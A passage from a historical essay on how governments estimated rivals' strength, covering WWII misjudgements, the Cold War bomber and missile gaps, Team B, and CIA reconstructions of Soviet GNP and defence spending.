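| Germany on the Soviet Union, 1941 | Expected the army and state to give way after the first defeats | Missed the trained reserves and the movement of factories | Gave little thought to British and American supplies |
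| Japan on the United States, 1941 | Hoped that Americans would tire of the war | Saw the scale of American industry but put shipbuilding far too low | Depended on Germany to defeat Britain |

Errors in these estimates mostly concern what a rival could become, rather than what it had on the first day of the war, and a measure of present strength can conceal that potential. Saitō (2015), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of the Outbreak of the Japanese-American War*, points out that at the outbreak the American military budget was only 2.1 times the Japanese one, a much smaller gap than in national product, steel or motor vehicles. An appraiser who compared budgets would have thought the two sides fairly close. The ratio was low because much of American industry had not yet converted to war production.

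Misjudgements about alliances and mobilisation also compound each other. The Japanese plan depended on Germany sinking ships faster than American yards could build them, so the error about welding made the judgement about Germany wrong too. Similarly, the longer Soviet reserves held out, the more time British and American supplies had to arrive.

### What captured records leave out

German files show roughly how many tanks the factories delivered. The Bombing Survey, Overy and Tooze could all use the ministry's figures, but they disagree about how many tanks the factories could have delivered under other management. The files don't list spare capacity, so historians have to infer it, much as wartime analysts did.

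The captured records can themselves be faulty. Speer's totals for the V-1 did not match the reports of the individual assembly plants, and Ruggles and Brodie gave up on finding a reliable figure. Their estimate of truck output for 1942 was 22 percent above the ministry's, but they suspected that the ministry had counted only trucks for the armed forces, so it is unclear which figure was wrong.

Documents are even weaker evidence of how an appraisal affected a decision. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, considered the Japanese decision of 1 December 1941 among the best documented in history, but scholars are still offering new explanations of it. Arisawa's story of the burned report survived for decades because it suited his reputation and the common picture of an army that would not listen, and because only one of the reports had been found.

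The largest distortion comes from which cases historians can study. Governments that underestimate a rival are more likely to attack it, and then more likely to lose and have their files seized. When an accurate appraisal persuades a cabinet to stay at peace, there is no war and usually no captured archive. Suppose governments make 100 appraisals, 50 accurate and 50 too low, and go to war on 20 of the low ones and 5 of the accurate ones. A historian who studies those 25 wars will find that 80 percent of the appraisals were too low, although the true share is half. Overestimates that deter a government from attacking are missing altogether, and historians can find them only by studying rivals that armed against each other for decades without fighting.

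## Cold War weapons counts checked by satellites and declassified files

Historians of Cold War estimates work mainly from American papers because no American team ever seized the Soviet Union's files. In 1993 and 1994, the CIA released redacted versions of most of its old estimates of the Soviet Union and promised that it had made no cuts to hide mistakes. Readers can follow a forecast through its yearly versions and compare it with later American reconnaissance photographs. A Soviet declaration also provides a check on the photographs. For the SALT II arms treaty of 1979, the Soviet government declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach America from Soviet soil. American negotiators, who had their own satellite count, accepted the figure.

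### The bomber gap

At the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow, the Soviet air force showed one new four-engine jet bomber, which Western analysts called the Bison. In April 1955, observers at the parade rehearsals saw ten in the air at once. *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper for the president's National Security Council, shows how US Air Force analysts turned that sighting into a forecast.

- If ten were flying together, they reasoned, at least seventeen must exist, since some aircraft are always out of service.
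- If seventeen existed, series production must have begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than analysts had assumed.
- A production line that old should reach 13 aircraft a month by the end of 1957, by which time it would have built 247.

The previous forecast had been for 50 Bisons in service by mid-1957. At an air display that summer, the same ten Bisons appear to have flown past in different formations, and observers inferred a fleet of up to 40. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of these estimates, those ten were probably all the Bisons built by then. Observers can reasonably infer a larger fleet from the aircraft they see on an ordinary day, but at a parade the hosts may fly every aircraft they have.

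Analysts also tried to estimate what the factories could build. CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* measured the plant that made the Bison, using German photographs from the Second World War. Floor space gives some indication of a plant's maximum output, but its actual output depends on orders.

In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a turboprop bomber, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The drafters admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with satisfactory confidence. They reasoned instead that Soviet leaders would feel obliged to threaten American nuclear bases and would build bombers in quantity because missiles would not be ready in time. The drafters also listed ways they might be wrong, including that Moscow would concentrate on missiles, which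 it did.

In the summer of 1956, the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, made its first flights over the Soviet Union. The U.S. Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison heavy bombers, but CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* recounts that photographs of nine bomber bases showed none. By May 1957, in CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), officials put the force at 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears, another heavy bomber. The agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for mid-1957. Officials still preferred to wait for the next annual estimate rather than publish a correction.

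| Date of estimate | Soviet heavy bombers forecast |
|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| August 1956 | About 800 by mid-1960 |
| November 1957 | 400–600 in 1960, including tankers |
| December 1958 | 100–200 in 1960, including tankers |
| Actual | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |

The last two forecasts come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son, a White House aide, compared them. The actual figures are Garthoff's. The count of existing bombers was roughly right by the spring of 1957, but that November the agencies were still forecasting two to three times as many as the Soviet Union ever had. They had photographs of the bombers, but they based the forecast on a theory about Soviet needs, which the photographs did not directly contradict.

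The same theory led the agencies to underestimate the medium bombers, which could hit Europe but could reach America only on one-way missions. For years they expected this force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it had more than twice that many.

### The missile gap

Soviet engineers tested their first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Until then, American intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be operational in 1960–61, which Garthoff considers close to the truth. The agencies then moved the date up to 1958 or 1959, a reaction he describes as somewhat panicked. In December 1957 they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961.

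Soviet ICBM tests stopped for much of 1958 and 1959. Air Force analysts thought the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. Analysts in the CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the engineers had run into trouble.

In August 1960 the agencies admitted in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* that they had still found no operational launch site and had no direct evidence of the rate of production. They tried to derive the number of missiles from Soviet requirements by calculating how many it would take to cripple the bases of America's bomber force, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be usable. In the end they drew up three illustrative programmes, and each agency picked the one it believed. The mid-1961 figures below come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

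| Agency, 1960 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Actual | 4 | No more than 209 |

Even the lowest estimate for 1961 was more than twelve times too high. The Army's intelligence chief came closest to seeing why when he objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that his colleagues were bound to overestimate because they had set it aside as insufficient.

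Soviet boasting probably made this harder. Khrushchev and his officials hinted at a large missile force and pointed to their successes in space. Analysts took such claims into account to some degree, since the contents page of the CIA's June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961) lists a section on "Pertinent Soviet Statements". American politicians repeated the alarm, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

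### Corona

American Corona satellites photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film back to earth in capsules. The first successful one flew in August 1960, and within about a year the intelligence agencies had enough clear film to search for launch sites. On 6 September 1961, Cabell wrote for the president that the June estimate of 50–100 operational ICBM launchers was probably too high (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). Two weeks later the agencies cut it to 10–25 in a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors have blacked out the sources in the published text, but Garthoff attributes the cut mostly to satellite photographs.

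The analysts believed that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. That was enough to rule out a large force. If ten more launch complexes had been scattered at random over those areas, the chance that all ten lay in the unphotographed half would have been about one in a thousand. The film showed five confirmed or possible complexes, including two in places nobody had suspected. Many of the suspected places were empty.

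Cabell found that analysts had wrongly assumed the Soviet Union was steadily deploying its first ICBM. The missile was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders had chosen to field only a few and wait for a better model, although they could have deployed many more. The earlier estimates had therefore misjudged Soviet intentions more than Soviet industrial capacity.

The new evidence lowered some figures, but the agencies kept their estimate of 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe, and became more confident in it. The Air Force's intelligence chief was unpersuaded and maintained that the Soviets had had about 50 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963.

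### Budgets and threat estimates

Analysts in the Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest estimates of Soviet ones, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. After the U-2 flights, the Air Force failed to get the extra B-52 bombers it had asked for, and some in Congress suspected that it had inflated the Soviet figures to justify them. In an earlier case, in March 1948, the American military governor in Germany cabled a warning that war might come. The CIA historian Donald Steury argues, in a chapter summarised by Haines and Leggett in *Watching the Bear*, that Army leaders seized on the cable because it would help them get a bigger defence budget.

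But self-interest can't explain the whole record. The State Department didn't buy missiles, and its intelligence bureau's 1960 estimate of the Soviet programme fell between the CIA's and the Air Force's. The Army and Navy were nearer the truth, but a low figure suited them too, so their accuracy is poor evidence that they were disinterested. By the mid-1960s, the Air Force was forecasting far too few Soviet missiles.

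### When the forecasts were too low

The Soviet Union began deploying ICBMs in large numbers in the second half of the 1960s. By then the agencies could count launchers well and forecast deployments a year or two ahead, because silos take time to dig. Garthoff reports that their longer-term forecasts were consistently too low.

| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
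| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In 1964 the Air Force dissented with a higher forecast of 600–900 Soviet ICBMs, which was still well short of the actual number. The analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and that a few hundred would do. They wrote that year that they did not expect the Soviets to try to match the American total, and no agency dissented from that judgment. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted deterrence and had decided it needed more than 1,000 ICBMs. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made the analysts reluctant to forecast another big build-up.

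Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, made the underestimates famous in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, a 1974 article in Foreign Policy. He attacked the widely held view that American overestimates had driven the arms race. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962. The force the Soviets later deployed exceeded the middle of the forecast range 49 times and the top 42 times.

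Morton Halperin, Jeremy Stone, Michael Nacht and others replied in the same journal. Because the series begins in 1962, it leaves out both the bomber gap and the missile gap. It also counts only missiles and bombers, leaving out defensive weapons, which the agencies overestimated. In the late 1960s they forecast that the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers. A 1972 treaty, tightened in 1974, limited the Soviets to 100 around Moscow.

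Wohlstetter was right about the years and weapons he chose, and his figures disprove the claim that American analysts always exaggerated. But the 51 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be, because largely the same analysts made similar forecasts each year from the same assumption about deterrence. The tally therefore mostly reflects one mistake that they took several years to correct.

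### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, thought the CIA was still complacent. Some of them sat on the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board and proposed that outsiders see the same secret data as the official estimators and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

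The outsiders became known as Team B. Two of their three panels covered narrow technical subjects, and the dispute was mostly about the third, which dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led that panel. Its members and advisers included former Defense Intelligence Agency head Daniel Graham, arms negotiator Paul Nitze and a young official named Paul Wolfowitz. The organisers had picked people known to take a harder view of Soviet aims than the CIA did.

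The exercise was a rough natural experiment because the official analysts and Team B had the same evidence, so any difference in their conclusions came from how they read it. The official analysts also disagreed among themselves. The main text of their 1976 estimate stated that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than America after a nuclear war. The State Department's analysts doubted that Soviet leaders saw this as a practical goal, while the military services believed that those leaders thought it attainable. Team B went further, writing that within ten years Moscow might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly.

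Several of Team B's claims were specific enough to check.

| Subject | Team B, 1976 | Outcome, according to Garthoff |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | About 500 by 1984, with a long range | 235, with a considerably shorter range |
| Accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | High, which fed fears for American silos | Lower than Team B estimated |
| Mobile anti-missile system | The Soviets would field one | They did not |
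| SS-20 medium-range missile | Might be upgraded to an ICBM | No upgrades |
| Civil defence | Part of a design to fight and win a nuclear war | Large but ineffective |
| Military effort | A build-up free of economic limits | Leaders had just slowed the growth of spending |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had taken part in arms talks with the Soviets and was not a neutral judge, but the bomber numbers and the missing anti-missile system don't depend on his politics. Team B's method was also unsound on submarine detection. The panel had no evidence that the Soviets had found a way to detect submarines without sound, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason to worry more, so no observation could have reassured it. By contrast, the Army's intelligence chief in 1960 wanted analysts to count a failed search as evidence against a large missile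 force.

Pipes defended the Team B exercise in Commentary in 1986, arguing that CIA analysts had credited Soviet planners with American ideas about deterrence. The forecasts of the 1960s give his argument some support, but the analysts' mistake doesn't prove that the Soviets were bent on victory. In 1995 a Pentagon contractor published interviews with former Soviet officers and officials and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. That counts against Team B, though the interviews are imperfect evidence because the men were recalling their own motives after losing the Cold War.

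The exercise had a serious design fault as a test of competitive analysis, because all the challengers leaned the same way. It could expose complacency in the official estimates but not exaggeration. Garthoff thinks Washington needed a more imaginative "Team C". The contest also ended without the two sides fully debating their differences, and someone soon leaked Team B's main conclusions to the press.

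### Counts, forecasts and motives

Once satellites were regularly photographing the Soviet Union, American analysts could count large objects with some precision, though a photograph of a silo did not show how accurate its missile was. In a declassified estimate published by The Black Vault, an online archive, analysts put the Soviet force on 1 October 1972 at 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 missile launchers on submarines and 195 heavy bombers and tankers. In 1961, they had been arguing over whether there were a few ICBM launchers or 125.

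Imagery helped much less with forecasts. In 1970 the agencies offered three possible future ICBM forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. The eventual total of 1,601 fell inside that range, which Garthoff considers too broad to have been very useful. The 1972 arms agreement had by then fixed the size of the force, and imagery could not have shown that decision in advance.

Judgements of Soviet intentions were even less reliable. In 1962 the agencies unanimously concluded that Soviet leaders probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. Within weeks, U-2 photographs showed the missile sites under construction. Errors of this kind are rarely exposed so quickly. *On Accuracy*, an essay by a CIA estimator, points out that many judgements in National Intelligence Estimates can never be checked because the facts never become available. Whether Soviet leaders of the 1970s wanted superiority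 or only parity is still partly a matter of opinion.

In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own forecasts of Soviet strategic forces. According to Fareed Zakaria's 2003 summary in Newsweek, the review found substantial overestimates in every year from 1974 to 1986. In 1975, for example, analysts predicted that the Soviets would replace 90 percent of their long-range bombers and missiles within ten years, but the actual figure was less than 60 percent. The forecasts had been too high in the 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again from the mid-1970s, even as the counts improved. The pace of replacement depended on how much Soviet leaders were willing and able to spend, so analysts needed an estimate of the Soviet economy to forecast it.

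## CIA estimates of the Soviet economy, recalculated after 1991

The Soviet economy limited how quickly Soviet leaders could replace their missiles, but the figures they published were a poor guide to what it could bear. Soviet statisticians used a Marxist definition of national income that left out most services. They valued output at prices officials had set and reported growth rates that few Western economists believed. CIA economists therefore compiled their own national accounts for the Soviet Union, starting in the early 1950s.

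Economists who re-examined the CIA's estimates after 1991 had more data but no true total to compare them with. Only in the late 1980s had Soviet statisticians begun to publish gross national product (GNP), the value of what a country's residents produce in a year, and they derived it from the old figures. Later Western recalculations depend on choices of method, much as the CIA's estimates did.

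### How the CIA rebuilt the accounts

CIA analysts took their method largely from Abram Bergson, an economist at Harvard, and his colleagues. Noren, who was one of the agency's economists, describes the work in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. Analysts picked a base year and searched Soviet statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers for information to fill in that year's accounts. They added up GNP by sector (industry, farming, transport and so on) and by use (consumption, investment, defence and administration).

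The analysts then corrected the prices. A Soviet coat was expensive partly because of a sales tax, and meat was cheap because the state subsidised it, so neither price reflected production costs. The analysts subtracted the taxes, added back the subsidies and included a charge for capital to get each sector's output at what economists call factor cost.

Analysts estimated GNP for years other than the base year by measuring the growth of each sector's output, in physical units such as tons of steel or metres of cloth where they could, and weighting it by the sector's share of GNP. Suppose industry makes up 40 percent of GNP and grows by 6 percent, farming makes up 25 percent and grows by 2 percent, and everything else grows by 4 percent. GNP then grows by 0.4 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 = 4.3 percent. With this method, the analysts could avoid using the official growth rates, which for industry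 were about two percentage points a year higher than their own.

A CIA study of the New Lands, a campaign to plough up the steppe in Kazakhstan and Siberia, is a good example of working from physical data. Noren reprints its summary in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*. Khrushchev expected at least 33 million tons of grain a year from 30 million hectares, or 1.1 tons a hectare. The analysts used sixteen years of wheat yields from the same region to estimate a long-run average of about 0.6 tons. They also assumed that farmers would have to leave at least half the land fallow, as Canadians did, and so projected 8–12 million tons from an eventual 40 million hectares. The assumption about fallow land was weaker than the yield estimate. Soviet plans called for sowing three-quarters of the land to grain, which at 0.6 tons a hectare gives 18 million tons, still not much more than half of Khrushchev's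 figure.

Tonnage is a poor measure of quality, and Soviet goods were often bad. Congress's auditors at GAO (1990) listed changes in quality among the main problems with the estimates, along with doubtful official statistics and unreported economic activity. GAO also told senators that it was having trouble getting information from the CIA.

### Why the choice of prices matters

To compare the Soviet economy with the American one, analysts had to value both at the same prices, and the result depended heavily on which country's prices they used. Suppose a rival makes 80 tanks and 20 cars in a year, and the home country makes 40 tanks and 100 cars. In the home country, a tank costs 2 and a car costs 1. In the rival country, where planners favour tank factories and neglect car factories, a tank costs 1 and a car costs 2.

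| | Tanks | Cars | Value at home prices | Value at the rival's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 80 | 20 | 180 | 120 |
| Home country | 40 | 100 | 180 | 240 |
| Rival as a share of home | | | 100% | 50% |

Both answers are correct. Each country makes a lot of what it can make cheaply, so it looks larger at the other country's prices, which are high for those goods. Economists often report the geometric mean, the square root of the two ratios multiplied together, which here is √(1.00 × 0.50) = 0.71, or 71 percent. This is a convenient compromise, but a reader who sees only 71 percent can't tell that the rival might be anywhere from half the home country's size to its equal.

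The same thing happened with the real figures. For 1955, the CIA's comparison came out as follows.

| Soviet output as a share of American | In roubles | In dollars | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 20.8% | 39.0% | 28.5% |
| Investment | 48.8% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| Defence | 75.3% | 94.3% | 84.3% |
| Administration | 152.5% | 152.1% | 152.3% |
| GNP | 26.8% | 53.4% | 37.8% |

Noren interprets the dollar comparison as a rough guide to how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the rouble comparison as a guide to how well each could produce the American mix. The dollar comparison might be more useful for assessing a long war, but it overstates the Soviet standard of living.

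To convert between roubles and dollars, analysts needed to know, for hundreds of products, how many roubles bought what a dollar bought. They bought Soviet goods and had American manufacturers of similar products appraise them. Many of the comparisons still overvalued the Soviet goods. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder, a CIA economist on assignment in Moscow, wore a drab skirt and a headscarf to go about the city as an ordinary citizen. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* quotes her conclusion that the agency's ratios favoured Soviet consumers far more than she had thought.

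Yuri Dikhanov, a World Bank economist who commented on the CIA's work, thought that the choice of prices might matter much more to such comparisons than false reporting, hidden military spending or even differences in quality. The CIA's *World Factbook* for 1987, for example, mistakenly put output per head in West Germany $100 below that in East Germany. One analyst had converted East German output by comparing purchasing power, while another had converted West German output at the market exchange rate of 1985, when an unusually strong dollar made it look smaller.

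MacEachin, in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, points out that a CIA handbook published the same year used one method for both countries and put West Germany 32 percent ahead. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because it implies that East Germans produced about three-quarters as much per head as West Germans, while most later recalculations put the figure closer to half.

### What the Soviet forces cost

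The published Soviet defence budget was a single, implausibly small number, so the CIA used building-block costing. Analysts estimated the men, ships, aircraft and missiles the Soviet Union had, then added up what they would cost at American prices. To measure the burden on the Soviet economy, analysts needed an estimate in roubles, so they used Soviet prices where they knew them and converted the dollar costs where they didn't. They had no physical units to count for research, which made that part of the total especially uncertain.

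The dollar figure is easy to misread, partly because it values Soviet conscripts at American pay. If the Soviet Union has 3 million conscripts and an American soldier earns $10,000 a year, their pay enters the estimate as $30 billion. If Congress raises American pay by a fifth, that amount rises to $36 billion, although nothing has changed in the Soviet Union. Dollar costs also make the Soviet effort look larger relative to the American one, for the reason given in the tank-and-car example. By the latest calculations that Noren cites, Soviet defence activities in 1973–87 exceeded American ones by 21 percent in dollars but only 7 percent in roubles.

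In May 1976, the year of the Team B exercise, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 from 34 billion roubles to 55–60 billion, and its estimate of defence's share of GNP from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. People usually describe this as a doubling. The estimate of the forces themselves barely changed. About 90 percent of the increase came from better information about Soviet prices and costs, and the rest from larger programmes.

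By that arithmetic, Soviet arms factories and bases were using some 55 to 70 percent more resources than analysts had thought, although the estimate of the forces themselves had barely changed. Soviet arms production was much less efficient than the CIA had believed, and each extra tank took more from Soviet consumers. The revision was also evidence that the leaders were willing to give up a lot for military power, and those who feared Moscow tended to notice this more than the inefficiency.

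Analysts then missed a levelling-off in Soviet spending on new weapons. Until 1982 they reported that defence spending was rising by 4–5 percent a year, and in 1981 a very large study concluded that it would have to keep rising through the decade. In 1983 the CIA announced that spending on new weapons had been flat since 1976. According to Noren, senior officials at the agency and the Pentagon resisted this finding, which came during President Reagan's own military build-up.

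Even the CIA's revised estimate of the defence burden was probably too low. In its later work the agency put defence at 14–16 percent of GNP from 1960 to 1990, or 16–18 percent around 1980 including aid to allies and other costs of empire. Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis in the early 1980s, guessed 25–40 percent. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* favours an estimate of about 25 percent by Irina Bystrova, a Russian historian, but she was measuring the output of the military-industrial complex, which included civilian goods such as refrigerators and television sets.

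Archives have not settled how much of Soviet GNP went to the military. Mark Harrison, a British economic historian, found a Soviet document that seemed to imply about 24 percent, but he later decided that it was probably a forgery. The share also depends on the estimate of GNP. Cutting that estimate by a quarter raises a 15 percent burden to 20 percent, even if the estimate of military spending stays the same.

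### From the economic race to the slowdown

The first long-range CIA forecast was fairly accurate. In December 1954, analysts projected that Soviet GNP would grow 4.2 to 4.8 percent a year until 1975, and thought growth of 5 percent or more unlikely. The agency later put the actual rate at 5.1 percent.

By the late 1950s, Soviet output had been growing much faster than American output. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told Congress in 1959 that Soviet industry was forecast to grow by 8 or 9 percent a year for another decade. If it did, he warned, the gap between the two economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970. In a televised debate in 1960, John F. Kennedy put Soviet output at 44 percent of America's and said he did not want to see it reach 60 or 70 percent.

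In January 1964 the CIA announced at a press conference that Soviet growth had fallen from 6–10 percent a year in the 1950s to under 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to brief the European allies. In *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, Trachtenberg (2018) notes that bad harvests accounted for much of the drop and that growth partly recovered, but the Soviet economy never again gained on the American one at its earlier pace.

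| Year | Soviet GNP as a share of American, according to the CIA | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | 1959 |
| 1961 | 48% | 1970 |
| 1969 | 51% | 1970 |
| 1975 | 58% | 1984 |
| 1983 | 55% | 1984 |

These figures don't form a single series, because analysts kept revising their price ratios. According to estimates made at the time, Soviet GNP grew by about 6.5 percent a year in the late 1950s and American GNP by less than 3 percent. At those rates, Soviet GNP would have risen from 38 percent of American GNP in 1955 to about 45 percent in 1960, but the CIA's 1984 paper gives 49 percent. The difference must come mostly from changes in how analysts measured the two economies.

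### The charge against the CIA

As the Soviet Union collapsed, critics accused the CIA of having failed to see it coming. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the agency, wrote that for thirty years the intelligence agencies had misinformed presidents about the size and growth of the Soviet economy, putting it at about three times its actual size. "They kept reporting that the economy was soaring!" he complained in 1990. Igor Birman, an émigré economist, had claimed in 1985 that Western specialists began to discuss Soviet economic problems only in 1981 or 1982. Martin Malia, a historian of Russia, thought these specialists had mistaken a dying system for a normal modern economy. Newspapers also criticized the CIA. In May 1990 a Deseret News editorial mocked it for putting Soviet output at about 60 percent of America's and for reporting that it had grown faster than West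 Germany's since 1981.

The most important reply came from a panel of outside economists, chaired by James Millar, that the House intelligence committee had asked to review the CIA's work. In its November 1991 report, the panel found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the agency's annual public reports since 1975 could have thought they described a booming economy. MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis from 1984 to 1989, made the same case at length, quoting 36 documents.

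Abraham Becker of the RAND Corporation, who had sat on an expert panel that advised the CIA, thought much of the hostility came from confusion. Readers took GNP for a measure of welfare, and William Casey, CIA director under Reagan, gave policymakers a different picture from the one his analysts gave. The large revisions to the defence figures did further damage, because the public saw them as serious intelligence failures and as signs that politics was shaping the estimates. Becker also thought the analysts had paid too little attention to what émigrés told them. Trachtenberg, a historian with less at stake, largely takes the CIA's side.

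The two camps often argued about different things. An analyst can be wrong about an economy's size and right about its growth rate, or understand why it is failing without knowing whether the government will fall.

### Size

The CIA overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, though by much less than Moynihan claimed. Angus Maddison, a leading historian of national accounts, published figures in 2009 in which the Soviet economy peaked around 1975 at about 45 percent of the size of the American one. The CIA's estimate for that time was 58 percent, while some other researchers' estimates were even lower than Maddison's.

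| Estimate | Soviet economy as a share of American | CIA figure too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison, around 1975 | 45% | 29% |
| Noren, correcting a CIA figure of 50% | At least 40% | At most 25% |
| Charles Wolf of RAND, correcting a CIA figure of about 50% | At most 30% | At least 67% |
| Moynihan, applied to the CIA's figure for 1975 | 19% | 200% |

Trachtenberg argues that a country as poor as some critics described could never have built the Soviet armed forces. This is a good answer to the joke that the Soviet Union was Upper Volta with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't rule out a figure like Wolf's, which would mean that the military burden was heavier than the CIA thought.

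Much of the disagreement is about what should count as output. *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* gives the example of Soviet fishermen who caught excellent fish, which factories then turned into tinned fish that was often inedible. The accounts recorded the tinning as value added, although it had destroyed nearly all the value of the fish. Excluding such waste would lower the estimate of the economy's size, while counting the black market properly would raise it somewhat.

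In 1989, CIA analysts tried to check their figure for Soviet GNP per head in 1980 by estimating it from physical indicators, using the relation between such indicators and GNP in other countries. They got $5,360, compared with $5,600 by their usual method. But both methods count a ton of poor steel the same as a ton of good steel, so the agreement is weak evidence about the quality of Soviet goods, the most serious source of doubt.

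Nearly all the errors overstated the size of the Soviet economy, and the analysts knew it. Their 1984 paper described its ratios as an upper bound. A range whose lower end allowed for quality would have been better, because most readers remembered only the number. The House panel objected particularly to the geometric mean, which it considered meaningless. MacEachin concedes that the CIA was still quoting a single figure of nearly 60 percent when the rouble and dollar ratios were more than 25 percentage points apart.

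### Growth

An economy's growth is easier to estimate than its size. If an analyst overstates output by 30 percent every year, the error cancels out when he calculates the growth rate. The rate is wrong only if the overstatement changes over time, for example because quality is falling or because factories are disguising price rises as product improvements.

The CIA reported average Soviet growth of 4.0 percent a year in 1966–75, 2.3 percent in 1976–80 and 2.2 percent in 1981–84. Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, judged that the agency's work had considerable merit, especially on growth, and that some of the criticism was unduly harsh.

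The critics had a stronger case about the Soviet Union's last decade. Herbert Meyer, an assistant to Casey, had visited the country and seen shortages getting worse, which he could not reconcile with growth of 2 or 3 percent. Anders Åslund argued that if growth had been near 2 percent, Gorbachev's hurry to reform would make no sense. MacEachin replied that GNP counts everything factories produce, including weapons and goods that nobody buys, so an economy can grow while its shops empty. That is true, but it shows only that the CIA's figure was possible.

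The Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin made his own estimates of Soviet growth from physical data. They were higher than the CIA's for the 1950s and lower from the late 1970s, at well under 1 percent a year in the early 1980s. If he was right, the CIA's figures for the final years were too high by a percentage point or more.

Wolf thought the CIA had consistently overstated Soviet growth by at least two percentage points a year. Over the 25 years from 1960, that error would make the economy look about 60 percent too large, which is close to the gap between his estimate of its size and the CIA's. His criticisms of the CIA's growth and size estimates are therefore largely the same criticism, and they are consistent only if the CIA had the size about right in 1960.

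None of this supports the claim that the agency reported a soaring economy. In *The CIA Vindicated*, an article that defends the agency, Berkowitz and Richelson admit that analysts wasted effort deciding whether growth was 2.0 or 2.5 percent, a precision the data could not support. When output began to fall, the CIA saw it quickly. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in May that the agency considered conditions at least twice as bad as the official figures, which already showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 8 percent.

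### The diagnosis of decline

The CIA and the academic economists explained well why Soviet growth was slowing, and did so fifteen years earlier than Birman remembered. Their main tool was growth accounting, in which an economist estimates how much output should have grown from added workers and machines, and attributes the rest of the growth to productivity, or how well the country uses them. The CIA usually assumed that a 1 percent rise in labour added about 0.75 percent to output, and a 1 percent rise in capital about 0.25 percent.

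Suppose labour grows by 2 percent a year and capital by 9 percent. Together they should add 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75 percent to output. If output grows by 6.5 percent, productivity accounts for the remaining 2.75 points. If output growth drops to 4.5 percent while labour and capital grow as before, productivity accounts for only 0.75 points. American analysts found roughly this pattern. A 1967 intelligence estimate reported that Soviet growth had fallen by about two points between the late 1950s and the early 1960s, and that productivity growth had fallen from 2.8 to 0.6 percent.

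In 1964 the CIA blamed the Soviet slowdown largely on a jump in defence spending. By 1970 its analysts had dropped this explanation because the economy had grown fastest when defence took a larger share of GNP, and investment's share had risen from about 23 percent in the late 1950s to 27 percent in 1969.

Bergson had seen why more investment would not help for long. The Soviet workforce was growing slowly, so unless productivity improved, sustaining GNP growth required the stock of machines and buildings to grow faster than GNP. The state therefore had to invest an ever larger share of GNP, leaving a smaller share for consumption. The CIA's analysts also thought that each additional machine was adding less to output than the one before.

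The remaining option was to use labour and capital more efficiently, which economists increasingly thought a centrally planned economy could not do. Gregory Grossman of Berkeley had argued in 1962 that the economy had become too complex for planners to manage without markets. In 1977 CIA analysts wrote that a serious reform would require the state to abolish compulsory plans for factories, stop rationing materials, free most prices and let managers work for profit. Gorbachev's 1987 programme included all four measures.

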